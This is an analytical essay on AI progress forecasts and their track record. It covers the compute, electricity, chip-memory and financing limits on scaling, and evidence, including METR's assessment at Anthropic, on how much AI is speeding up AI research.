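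These are forecasts of what a panel will think in the future. This approach helps settle vague questions, but the results are easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report that presented 23% as the probability of rapid progress by 2030. The figure was the average expert's estimate of the share of panellists who would say that rapid progress had happened. The correction appears in the institute's *Introducing LEAP*.

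In a survey that ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the panel's median expert also expected the best 80% time horizon to rise from 1.5 hours when the survey opened to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos, so most of the progress expected by the end of the year had arrived before the survey closed. This is a reason to doubt that the panel judged the pace of progress well, though it doesn't refute a date of 2050 for a definition that covers every desk job in the economy.

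Forecasting websites, where anyone can enter a prediction, give earlier dates than the surveys. The median for AGI on Metaculus, the best known, moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. Definitions again explain part of the gap. Forecasting questions need concrete tests so that they can be settled, and passing those tests tends to be easier than achieving AGI as most people understand it.

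Company leaders use other thresholds. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has predicted a model that seems like a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation in two or three years, and a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" in 2026 or 2027, with 2030 as the outer limit. *The case for AGI by 2030* points out that these are different ideas with overlapping dates. Two people who forecast AGI for 2027 and 2050 may define it differently and still make similar predictions for next year's models. A government needs to know which threshold its plans depend on, because a tool that helps every civil servant write faster requires a very different budget from a system that replaces the ministry.

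### From a long task to a job

Forecasters who extrapolate trends also tend to treat a level of capability as if it were a job. If a model can do tasks that take a person a month, they may be tempted to call it an employee and multiply by the number of copies that the chips can run.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, made this mistake about radiologists. In 2016 he predicted that within five years computers would read scans better than any human and the profession would be finished. Ten years later, about a hundred AI systems are approved for interpreting scans, and there are still plenty of radiologists. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against regulating AI, quotes him explaining that cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them, and that he had based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans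 and never talked to patients. Hinton was too early about the capability and wrong about what would follow from it, so his forecast is a warning against treating premise 3 as a consequence of premise 2.

In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2025) observed that AI companies were paying to train models in individual skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. He argued that this training would be a waste of money if models were close to learning on the job as human workers do, and concluded that the companies were not acting as if AGI were imminent. He conceded that the training makes sense for common tools, because it is cheaper to train a skill once than to have every copy of a model learn it separately. Zvi includes Patel's timeline in his coverage of the November 2026 round of shorter timelines.

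Cotra, who now works at METR, argues in the opposite direction in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026). She writes that very few tasks are really a year long. Debugging one failing test is hard to split among several people, but a project that takes a person a year is mostly a collection of smaller tasks that a team would divide up. If AI agents can reliably do 80-hour tasks, a manager agent might assign pieces of a huge project to other agents and keep records to coordinate the work. Cotra doubts this will fully work, since splitting up a six-month project well may itself be a two-month task. If it works even partly, though, the horizon could jump from weeks to years with little warning.

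Cotra sees long work as mainly many short tasks, while Patel sees it as mainly accumulated knowledge of a particular place and its people. Software projects fit Cotra's description better than nursing or diplomacy do. So a forecast that AI will do month-long coding tasks by 2027 could be right and still be little help in predicting how soon AI could run a hospital ward.

### The track record

Capability forecasts from recent years have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. By his reckoning, anyone who expected what the leaders promised within six months to take six to eighteen months would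 have done well.

The table puts some of these forecasts beside the results.

| What people forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics (Todd, August 2025) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd, August 2025) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics (over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024) | about 2054 | apparently September 2026 |
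| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 (AI 2027) | $38 billion | about $65 billion |

Todd was more optimistic than most other forecasters about both tests. He blames two mistakes for guessing too low. In early 2025 he could not tell whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he aimed halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. He also read percentages too literally. A rise from 2% to 4% on a hard test is a doubling, and if that pace held, the next model would score 8%, not 6%.

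The researchers' most embarrassing forecast was about mathematics, and it matters because it had nothing to do with a benchmark. They were asked when AI would solve an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions with a million-dollar reward each. In September 2026, 28 years before the median date they gave, an OpenAI system seems to have solved one of the seven, about the equations of fluid flow. Todd notes that formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Experts who were this wrong on a clear question deserve less deference when they give 2047 or 2116 for a vague one.

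Some groups did better, and accuracy evidently depends a lot on who answers and when. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* covers a survey in which the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%; the actual result was 40.7%. The respondents were also about right on a set of AI research tasks and fairly close on two other tests, but they were 20 points too low on a test of hacking skills. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared a 2016 survey of 352 AI scientists with events about six years later and judged its forecasts of 32 milestones "just right" overall. The annual State of AI Report, which grades its own predictions for the coming year, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018.

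Cotra's own forecast lasted about a month. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. The old trend implied just under 20 hours. In February, Opus 4.6's horizon was measured at about 12 hours. She did not take that figure literally, but noted that the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. She also said she no longer knew of a solid trend that ruled out fully automated AI research within the year, though she put the chance at only about 10%.

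AI 2027 has fared better than its critics expected. Todd cites its authors' estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts he looked at. Naam objects that the scenario greatly overstates the length of the tasks AI can do in real research. Both could be right, since Todd's comparison relies on revenue and test scores while Naam's uses companies' internal records of messy work.

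Harris (2026), in *How did Leopold do?*, used Claude to compare the claims in Aschenbrenner's essay with evidence available in March 2026, and Google's Gemini to look for errors. Investment in infrastructure and gains in algorithmic efficiency were ahead of Aschenbrenner's predictions, and benchmark results broadly matched them. AI revenue was behind, at $60 billion a year against the $100 billion he had predicted for mid-2026. He had meant the revenue of a single big technology company, and by that standard he was still too early. Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year, according to Zvi in *AI #190*. But Anthropic and OpenAI together passed $100 billion a year in July, so by their combined revenue he was wrong by months.

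He wrongly expected open models to fade and American companies to keep their methods secret, and he did not foresee that Chinese laboratories would make real innovations of their own. The government project he predicted for 2027 or 2028 is not yet due, though Harris found official action lagging behind his expectations. So his forecasts were most accurate on spending and capability, which support premises 1 and 2, and least accurate on who would have the technology, which premise 4 depends on.

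Critics have long distrusted the forecasters' motives, partly because of Aschenbrenner's investment fund, and Sarma and colleagues note that the companies with the boldest timelines are often the ones spending the most. These suspicions were a good reason to check the forecasts, but so far they have been more accurate than those of disinterested outsiders, at least on near-term capability. Some of that may be because companies help set the goals by which forecasts are judged. OpenAI, for example, set itself the goal of an "automated research intern" by September 2026 and then announced that it had met it, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026).

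Forecasts can also help to fulfil themselves. Gordon Moore said that his prediction about computer chips became more or less self-fulfilling, because every manufacturer knew that missing the predicted pace meant falling behind competitors. Similarly, a confident AI forecast attracts money, which buys the compute that produces the progress it predicted. But if investors lost confidence, the trend would slow for reasons that benchmarks don't measure.

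### Good scores and AGI dates

Epoch AI found that people who expected AGI soon and people who expected it late predicted the 2025 benchmarks about equally well, so accuracy on short-term forecasts does not settle when AGI will arrive. Someone can be right about next year's test scores while holding almost any view about the 2030s, because the disagreement is about whether models can learn on the job, how much of a job consists of checkable tasks, and how quickly organisations adapt. For example, Todd finds that he and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not visibly change GDP or employment by now, even though the models were far better than they had expected.

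No forecaster has a track record on AGI itself, because it has not happened. The predicted dates that have already passed came mostly from informal predictions with vague targets. In an analysis of 95 such predictions, which Sarma and colleagues cite, those of experts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts. Forecasters have also tended to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they were asked, though the data for that pattern are thin. Forecasters who have recently kept underestimating progress on every measure they can check have probably also underestimated it on some they cannot check. That supports giving early dates more weight than the surveys do, but it does not show how much more.

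Investment decisions also depend on conditional forecasts. A finance ministry needs to know how much sooner a capability would arrive, or how much longer a lead would last, if it spent the money. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier on questions of the form "if this happens, how likely is that?", they did significantly worse. Even a correct answer may not reveal cause and effect, since the countries that spend most on AI may be the ones where it would have advanced fastest anyway.

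## Chips, power and money as drivers and limits of the trend

How much sooner a capability would arrive if a government spent more depends on what has driven the trend so far. Developers use more compute to train each generation of models, and they also find better methods and better data. Effective compute, the quantity that Aschenbrenner extrapolated, is the product of the two:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

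The efficiency gain is the factor by which better methods and data reduce the compute needed for the same result. It multiplies with the amount of compute used, so the yearly growth factors of the two also multiply.

### Growth in training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Over the same period, training costs have grown about 3.5 times a year, while AI chip performance per dollar is growing about 1.5 times a year. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.5 gives roughly five, so better chips explain about a quarter of the growth (measured in orders of magnitude) and bigger budgets explain the rest.

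The most recent part of the trend is also less certain, because the leading companies have disclosed little about the size of their training runs since early 2025. Chip makers' output is easier to track. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows by a factor of about 2.5 a year, half the factor for the training trend.

### How fast efficiency improves

Researchers estimate the efficiency gain by choosing a level of performance and measuring how quickly the compute needed to reach it falls. A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which used 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, found that the compute needed halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 each year.

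Other estimates differ widely, partly because they count different things. Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, holds training data and model size fixed and gets about 1.6 times a year. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) counts any improvement, including in post-training, that let a later model match an earlier score with less compute, and gets 16 to 60 times a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI reviewed the evidence in February 2026, called it "pretty shoddy", and guessed 10 times a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

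The table shows how long effective compute would take to grow 100,000-fold, the increase that Aschenbrenner credited with the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The last column assumes that training compute grows only as fast as chip output.

| Estimate of the efficiency gain | Gain per year | Time if training compute grows 5× a year | Time if it grows 2.5× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach (data and model size fixed) | 1.6× | 5.5 years | 8.3 years |
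| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7× | 4.4 years | 6.0 years |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10× | 2.9 years | 3.6 years |

Halving the growth rate of compute would cause a delay of only about eight months if Ho's guess is right, but nearly three years if Gundlach's figure is. The value of buying more chips therefore depends on a number that nobody knows to within a factor of five.

The table also treats the two terms as independent, but they may not be. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed well-known innovations from small models one at a time and measured the loss. These innovations accounted for a gain of less than 10 times, while the earlier study had implied a total gain of 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. The researchers then trained Transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older type of network,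 at increasing scales. The Transformer's advantage was about 6 times at 10^15 operations and 26 times at 3 × 10^16. If it keeps widening at that rate, it will pass 20,000 times at 10^23.

On this account, much of the apparent stream of inventions was a few inventions that produced larger gains as companies bought more compute, so slower growth in compute would also slow efficiency gains. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so the last five orders of magnitude are extrapolation. Ho thinks better data explains part of the gain instead, since models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Data would then compete with compute for investment, and OpenAI and Anthropic already spend billions of dollars on data.

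### Where a developer's chips go

Developers split their compute between research and development (R&D) and inference, which is running models to answer users. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 split at roughly even. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on R&D compute that year and $2.7 billion on inference, according to Epoch AI's breakdown of company spending.

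Most R&D compute goes to work other than the final training of released models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024 but only 9.6% of it on final training runs. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The same calculation gave 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their accounts when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

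A government that prices a national frontier model by its final training run would therefore budget for about a tenth of the R&D compute that a leader uses, and nothing for serving the public. The same figures are also a reason to let others go first. If most R&D compute goes to finding out what works, a developer that can learn this from the leader should be able to skip much of that work. MiniMax's higher share for the final run fits this idea, and Anthropic has accused it of copying Claude's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Z.ai's share does not fit, and three companies are too few to settle the question.

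A leading AI company whose stock of chips grows slowly can still make its next training run much larger by moving chips from other work, at least for a year or two.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs an advanced logic die to do the arithmetic, high-bandwidth memory to supply it with data, and a packaging process that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon) used over 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If they run short of logic, they can outbid the makers of phones and laptops, but for more memory they would mostly have to outbid each other.

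The shortage has shifted from one chip component to another as suppliers expanded. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) identifies packaging as the main limit in late 2024 and early 2025, followed by memory, which has effectively sold out and should stay scarce through 2027. Customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at the memory maker SK Hynix. Logic may be the next limit, as Nvidia's new chips move to a more advanced manufacturing process. Some of the extra spending already goes to higher prices. FactSet (2026) cites more expensive components, especially memory, as one reason companies raised their spending plans this year.

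Forecasts based on these shortages have still been too cautious. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), a supplement to AI 2027, predicted that packaging and memory would limit growth in the world's AI compute to 2.25 times a year, but the total roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that shipments of Google's own chips doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s.

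The leading developers' computing power has grown even faster than the world total, so their share has risen. At the end of 2025 OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI laboratory and SpaceX's AI arm together used about 6 million H100-equivalents, out of perhaps 16 million in operation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute each year while the total triples. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

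After that they could grow only as fast as the whole industry. If chips give 1.5 times as much performance per dollar each year, spending would have to rise about 2.7 times a year for the industry's total compute to grow fourfold. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, spending would pass $7 trillion in 2029, several percent of world output. Epoch AI concludes that compute can't keep growing at this rate unless AI greatly speeds up the economy. It doesn't expect a sudden halt, because a constant budget still adds chips every year and the chips keep improving.

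### Electricity

American AI data centres will need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average American generating capacity and 2.5% of China's, but about half of France's and 90% of Britain's. The total is manageable for the United States, and the difficulty is getting power to a particular site soon enough.

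*The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports waits of up to seven years for power in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives typical lead times of two to four years for large gas turbines and one to three for large transformers. The grid consultant Rob Gramlich told Fortune (2026) that the industry "got out of practice" during 25 years of barely growing demand for power. Data centres account for only about half of the new demand, so they compete with factories, electric cars and heating for the same engineers and equipment.

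Developers increasingly avoid the wait for a grid connection by generating electricity on site. In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) expect more than half of the data centres built each year to do so by 2028. CSIS cites xAI, which rented mobile gas generators for its Memphis site because grid power would have taken too long. So far, slow grid connections have made computing more expensive and polluting, more than they have limited its total amount. CSIS argues that the big cloud companies cannot power all the chips they already own, which would make electricity a tighter limit than chips. But according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, so at least the largest projects are getting power.

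### Construction time

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated how the wait between planning and using new compute lengthens as projects grow. Its estimates, in simplified form, were these:

| What the developer must do | Spending on compute | Wait |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | about $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
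| Build a very large data centre and power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | about $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | about $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Each tenfold increase in the scale of a cluster adds about a year to the wait for it. OpenAI then had more than $15 billion worth of compute, which was growing 2.2-fold a year, and at that pace a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2030. Epoch AI moved the date to about 2035 to account for the longer waits.

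The five-year delay comes from Epoch AI's assumption that investors would pay for one stage, wait to see what it earned and only then pay for the next, so every longer wait pushes back all the later stages. Simply adding one year for each tenfold step in spending would give a delay of about two years, because there are fewer than two such steps between $15 billion and $1 trillion.

Construction in 2026 supports the estimated build times for individual sites better than it supports the predicted slowdown. Gigawatt data centres take about 2.1 years to build, close to the estimate, although GlobeSt (2026) reports a range from just over one year to 3.6 years. Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana is ahead of the schedule Epoch AI used, which had it passing 1.5 gigawatts in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI now expects the site to hold 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, more than twice the computing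 capacity of today's largest site.

Spending has not slowed either. OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 budget, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at four times a year. Investors evidently did not wait for results from each stage before funding the next. But nobody has yet tried a project large enough to need its own chip factories, the scale at which the table's longest waits begin, so spending in 2026 cannot confirm or refute the date of 2035. It does show that the slowdown had not begun at tens of billions of dollars, a scale at which the estimate already allowed for some slowing.

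### Finance

The largest American companies plan to spend as much as $828 billion in total this year, and many of them now plan to spend more than they earn in cash. Epoch AI compared the capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle with their operating cash flow, the cash their businesses bring in before investment. From 2023 to early 2026, spending grew about 70% a year and cash flow about 23%. If these trends continued, spending would overtake cash flow around the third quarter of 2026.

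Capital spending already exceeds operating cash flow at some companies. Alphabet's free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, turned negative in the second quarter for the first time since its shares began trading in 2004. Fortune (2026) reports that the shares fell more than 7% in a day after Alphabet announced this and raised its spending plans. Oracle's capital spending reached 174% of its operating cash flow in its 2026 financial year, and The Next Web (2026) notes that its credit rating is one notch above junk. In July, FactSet expected free cash flow to fall to around zero or below this financial year at Amazon, Meta and Oracle.

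If both growth rates continued, spending would rise 38% a year relative to cash. One year after spending overtook cash, the five companies would need savings, lenders or new shareholders to cover about 28% of their capital spending, and after two years nearly half. Analysts expect spending to pass $1 trillion in 2027, and the credit-rating agency Moody's has warned that the plans could weaken these companies' credit, according to The Daily Upside's *Meta, Microsoft and Amazon Test Limits of Investor Appetite for AI Spending*. All five are still profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its life, so negative free cash flow makes them dependent on outside money but doesn't mean they are failing.

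Outside money has so far been available. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's data centres and chips. Investors led by the asset manager Apollo committed $34.5 billion to a company set up to buy Google-designed chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years. The chip maker Broadcom promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of this if Anthropic stopped paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the largest guaranteed portion but required 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee. Google gave similar support to five data-centre projects that had borrowed about $15 billion. Lenders arranged much of this financing before Anthropic's revenue began growing rapidly, so Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on AI compute.

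That argument is persuasive for the next year or two. But the guarantees are risky because the guarantors are also the suppliers. If demand for AI fell, Broadcom would lose chip sales just as it had to pay up to $29 billion on its guarantee, and lenders might withdraw from every similar deal at once. How long lenders keep financing these deals depends on whether the spending earns a return.

### Whether the limits are a reason to hurry

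People draw opposite conclusions from these limits. US Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference that data centres "can't get enough power" and called for removing the constraints, according to Energy Intelligence's *US Grid Constraints Dent Data Center Demand Outlook*. The Institute for Progress (IFP) argues that staying at the frontier will probably require the ability to build five-gigawatt clusters within five years. On this view, a shortage of inputs is holding back progress, so a government that supplies them sooner gets the capability sooner. Others infer from the same shortages that the trend will slow whatever governments do, because permits cannot keep spending growing 2.7-fold a year for long.

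Both can be right, because they concern different years. Memory already on order and sites under construction largely determine how much compute will exist through 2027, and evidence from 2026 supports continued fast growth until then. Most turbines ordered today will arrive between 2028 and 2030, around when the leading developers could have no more compute to take over from others. Faster permits could soften a slowdown in those years but could not prevent one unless, by then, AI had raised economic growth or AI systems doing AI research had found large gains that need little extra compute.

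Faster permitting also raises a country's share of the world's AI computing power more than it raises the total. As long as memory is the tightest limit, an American site that opens a year early mostly gets chips that would otherwise have gone to a site elsewhere. Works in Progress, a magazine about economic growth, argues in *Why American data centers can’t plug in* (2026) that the United States already has enough electricity and needs to get it to the sites. If so, the cheapest way to speed up construction is to fix the connections, which would take much less public money than buying chips that private companies are already queuing for.

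## AI that speeds up AI research

Chips, power and money limit how fast companies can add compute, but effective compute also grows when researchers find better methods. AI models now do much of the day-to-day research work. If better models speed up research, and faster research produces better models, the capability trend could steepen without extra spending on chips.

### How the loop works

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* traces how the company's own work has changed. Until 2023, people wrote the code themselves. They then began asking chatbots for short pieces of code and pasting them into their text editors. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited whole files, and today's agents run the code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In a further stage, which Anthropic does not date, agents would build and train their own successors.

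A researcher today might describe a change to the training method to an agent, which writes the code, launches a small training run, reads the results and suggests what to try next. The researcher tests more ideas in a week, and a few of them reduce the compute needed for a given result. The next model is therefore more capable for the same compute, which makes it a better research assistant.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good concluded that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably set off an "intelligence explosion". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows why this does not follow. The strength of the feedback loop between better AI and faster AI research is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link weakens the whole loop. Ideas may also get harder to find. In industries from agriculture to semiconductors,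 steady progress has taken ever more research effort.

### What happens if AI can speed up only half the work

Suppose researchers spend half their time writing code and the other half on things AI cannot speed up, such as deciding what to try and waiting for training runs. If AI made the coding instantaneous, a ten-week project would still take five weeks, so research would at most double in speed. More generally:

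speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s / g)

Here s is the share of the time spent on work that AI can speed up, and g is how many times faster AI makes that work.

| Share of work AI speeds up | 4 times faster | 10 times faster | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6× | 1.8× | 2× |
| 80% | 2.5× | 3.6× | 5× |
| 95% | 3.5× | 6.9× | 20× |

In the top row, perfect coding agents speed up research only slightly more than good ones do. Research speeds up much more when AI spreads to new kinds of work, and the biggest increases come when only a few tasks are left for people.

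The formula treats code as useful only in fixed proportion to other work, which does not fit Anthropic's experience. The company reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. With coding at half of the work, fixed proportions would have let code output at most double. METR researcher Kwa (2026) infers that extra code can partly make up for scarce thinking time, a personal view that some colleagues dispute. The standard economic formula for inputs that partly replace each other raises the increase in code to the power of coding's share of the time, so each researcher would get about 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8 times as much done.

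The company as a whole gains less than each researcher does, because experiments need chips as well as people. If labour counts for about 55% of research input, as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests and Kwa assumes, the overall gain is 2.83^0.55 ≈ 1.8. Some of the extra code is also padding. In a METR trial with early-2025 models, developers who used AI wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task. Correcting for that lowers the gain per researcher to about two.

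Earlier estimates were lower. In early 2026, *My picture of the present in AI* put the speed-up at 1.6 times for engineering but only 1.15 to 1.2 times for overall AI progress. The overall figure is smaller because engineering is only part of the labour and better methods are only part of progress.

### METR's measurement at Anthropic

Outsiders had to build these estimates from a few published figures. METR's staff had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November.

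According to the extracts Zvi quotes, METR's evidence included records of training compute, algorithmic efficiency, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, along with about 15 interviews with key staff. METR also saw benchmark scores for unreleased Anthropic models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that three of these, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October.

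METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Anthropic had published a lower figure, 1.7 times, with its Haiku 5.5 model. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR's figure is higher because it includes the unreleased models. Those models also follow the faster trend. Without them, as Zvi points out, someone could argue that there was a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

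METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to the use of AI, though this estimate is very uncertain. If Anthropic now makes an extra year's worth of progress every year, AI would account for roughly ten months of that extra progress.

Human ideas can produce a similar pattern. METR thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic credited people with the jump to Mythos in spring 2026. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes the company as saying that it interviewed the researchers involved and found they had made the advances without significant help from the weaker models available at the time.

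A change in method can also make a trend steeper. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures combined. A fourth measure showed no acceleration. But reasoning models had been on sale for about a year by October 2025, so the switch to them cannot easily explain a change that began then.

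METR lists several ways it could be wrong. Anthropic's index consists of tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate the improvement in other work, and the company's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look faster by comparison. But AI may also take over more research tasks and raise the pace again. METR saw no serious bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data for the next 12 months, but its understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work, and it has little confidence in that conclusion.

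Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and it cut most of the evidence METR found most informative from a full report of about 100 pages. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That is a respectable safety argument, though the secrecy also protects a company about to sell shares to the public.

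KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration, which makes it less likely that METR was simply repeating the company's message.

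The most striking and least reliable number in the assessment comes from informal Slack polls, in which users of Anthropic's best internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR called the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of such surveys in May, partly because of the small sample and the framing of the questions. In an earlier METR trial, open-source developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Under Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold gain in labour would produce a nearly fourfold gain in research speed (12^0.55 ≈ 3.9), about twice what METR measured.

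### Choosing which experiment to run

AI speeds up coding more than judgement, so choosing experiments is likely to limit how much AI can speed up AI research. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured that choice separately in *TasteVal*. They wrote eight open-ended research tasks, in areas such as selecting training data and fine-tuning models, and kept them secret so that no model could have trained on them.

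The model under test describes an experiment, and a separate coding agent writes the code, runs it on a single H100 and reports back. The model then decides what to try next, and the process repeats until it has used 40 hours of chip time. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts to work under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and used the best human attempt on each task as the standard. If an expert needs 40 hours to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model has a compute multiplier of 2.

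Claude Opus 5.5 had a speed multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), which means it matches the best expert's 40-hour result in about 17 hours. An average run cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with 14 months previously.

The quality of the final results has not accelerated in the same way, and has doubled about every 15 months throughout. Models are quickly getting faster at reaching a good result, but their ability to surpass it is improving at a steady rate, and a developer at the frontier has to surpass what others have done. Jaffe and Sherburn also classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either, so this is weak evidence on whether people are better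 at inventing things. The strongest experts were better at judging results. They measured how much scores varied by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

Frontier researchers seldom have a ready-made score to optimize. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, though four tasks are too few to be sure the drop is real. The benchmark also doesn't test the ability to choose which problem to work on.

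### Whether the acceleration could sustain itself

A doubled pace is different from a pace that keeps rising. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if AI alone can keep increasing the speed of progress while the number of researchers and the amount of compute stay fixed. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

return to research × research gain per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

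The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. One estimate puts it at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. Each unit of algorithmic efficiency, measured in natural logarithms, adds about 6.5 points to Epoch's index of AI capabilities. A one-point gain on the index would therefore lead to at least one more point if it made research at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

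Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in productivity by spring 2026. That is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09). The engineers probably overstated the gain, but even the reported figure is well short of the threshold, which would have required roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2 had.

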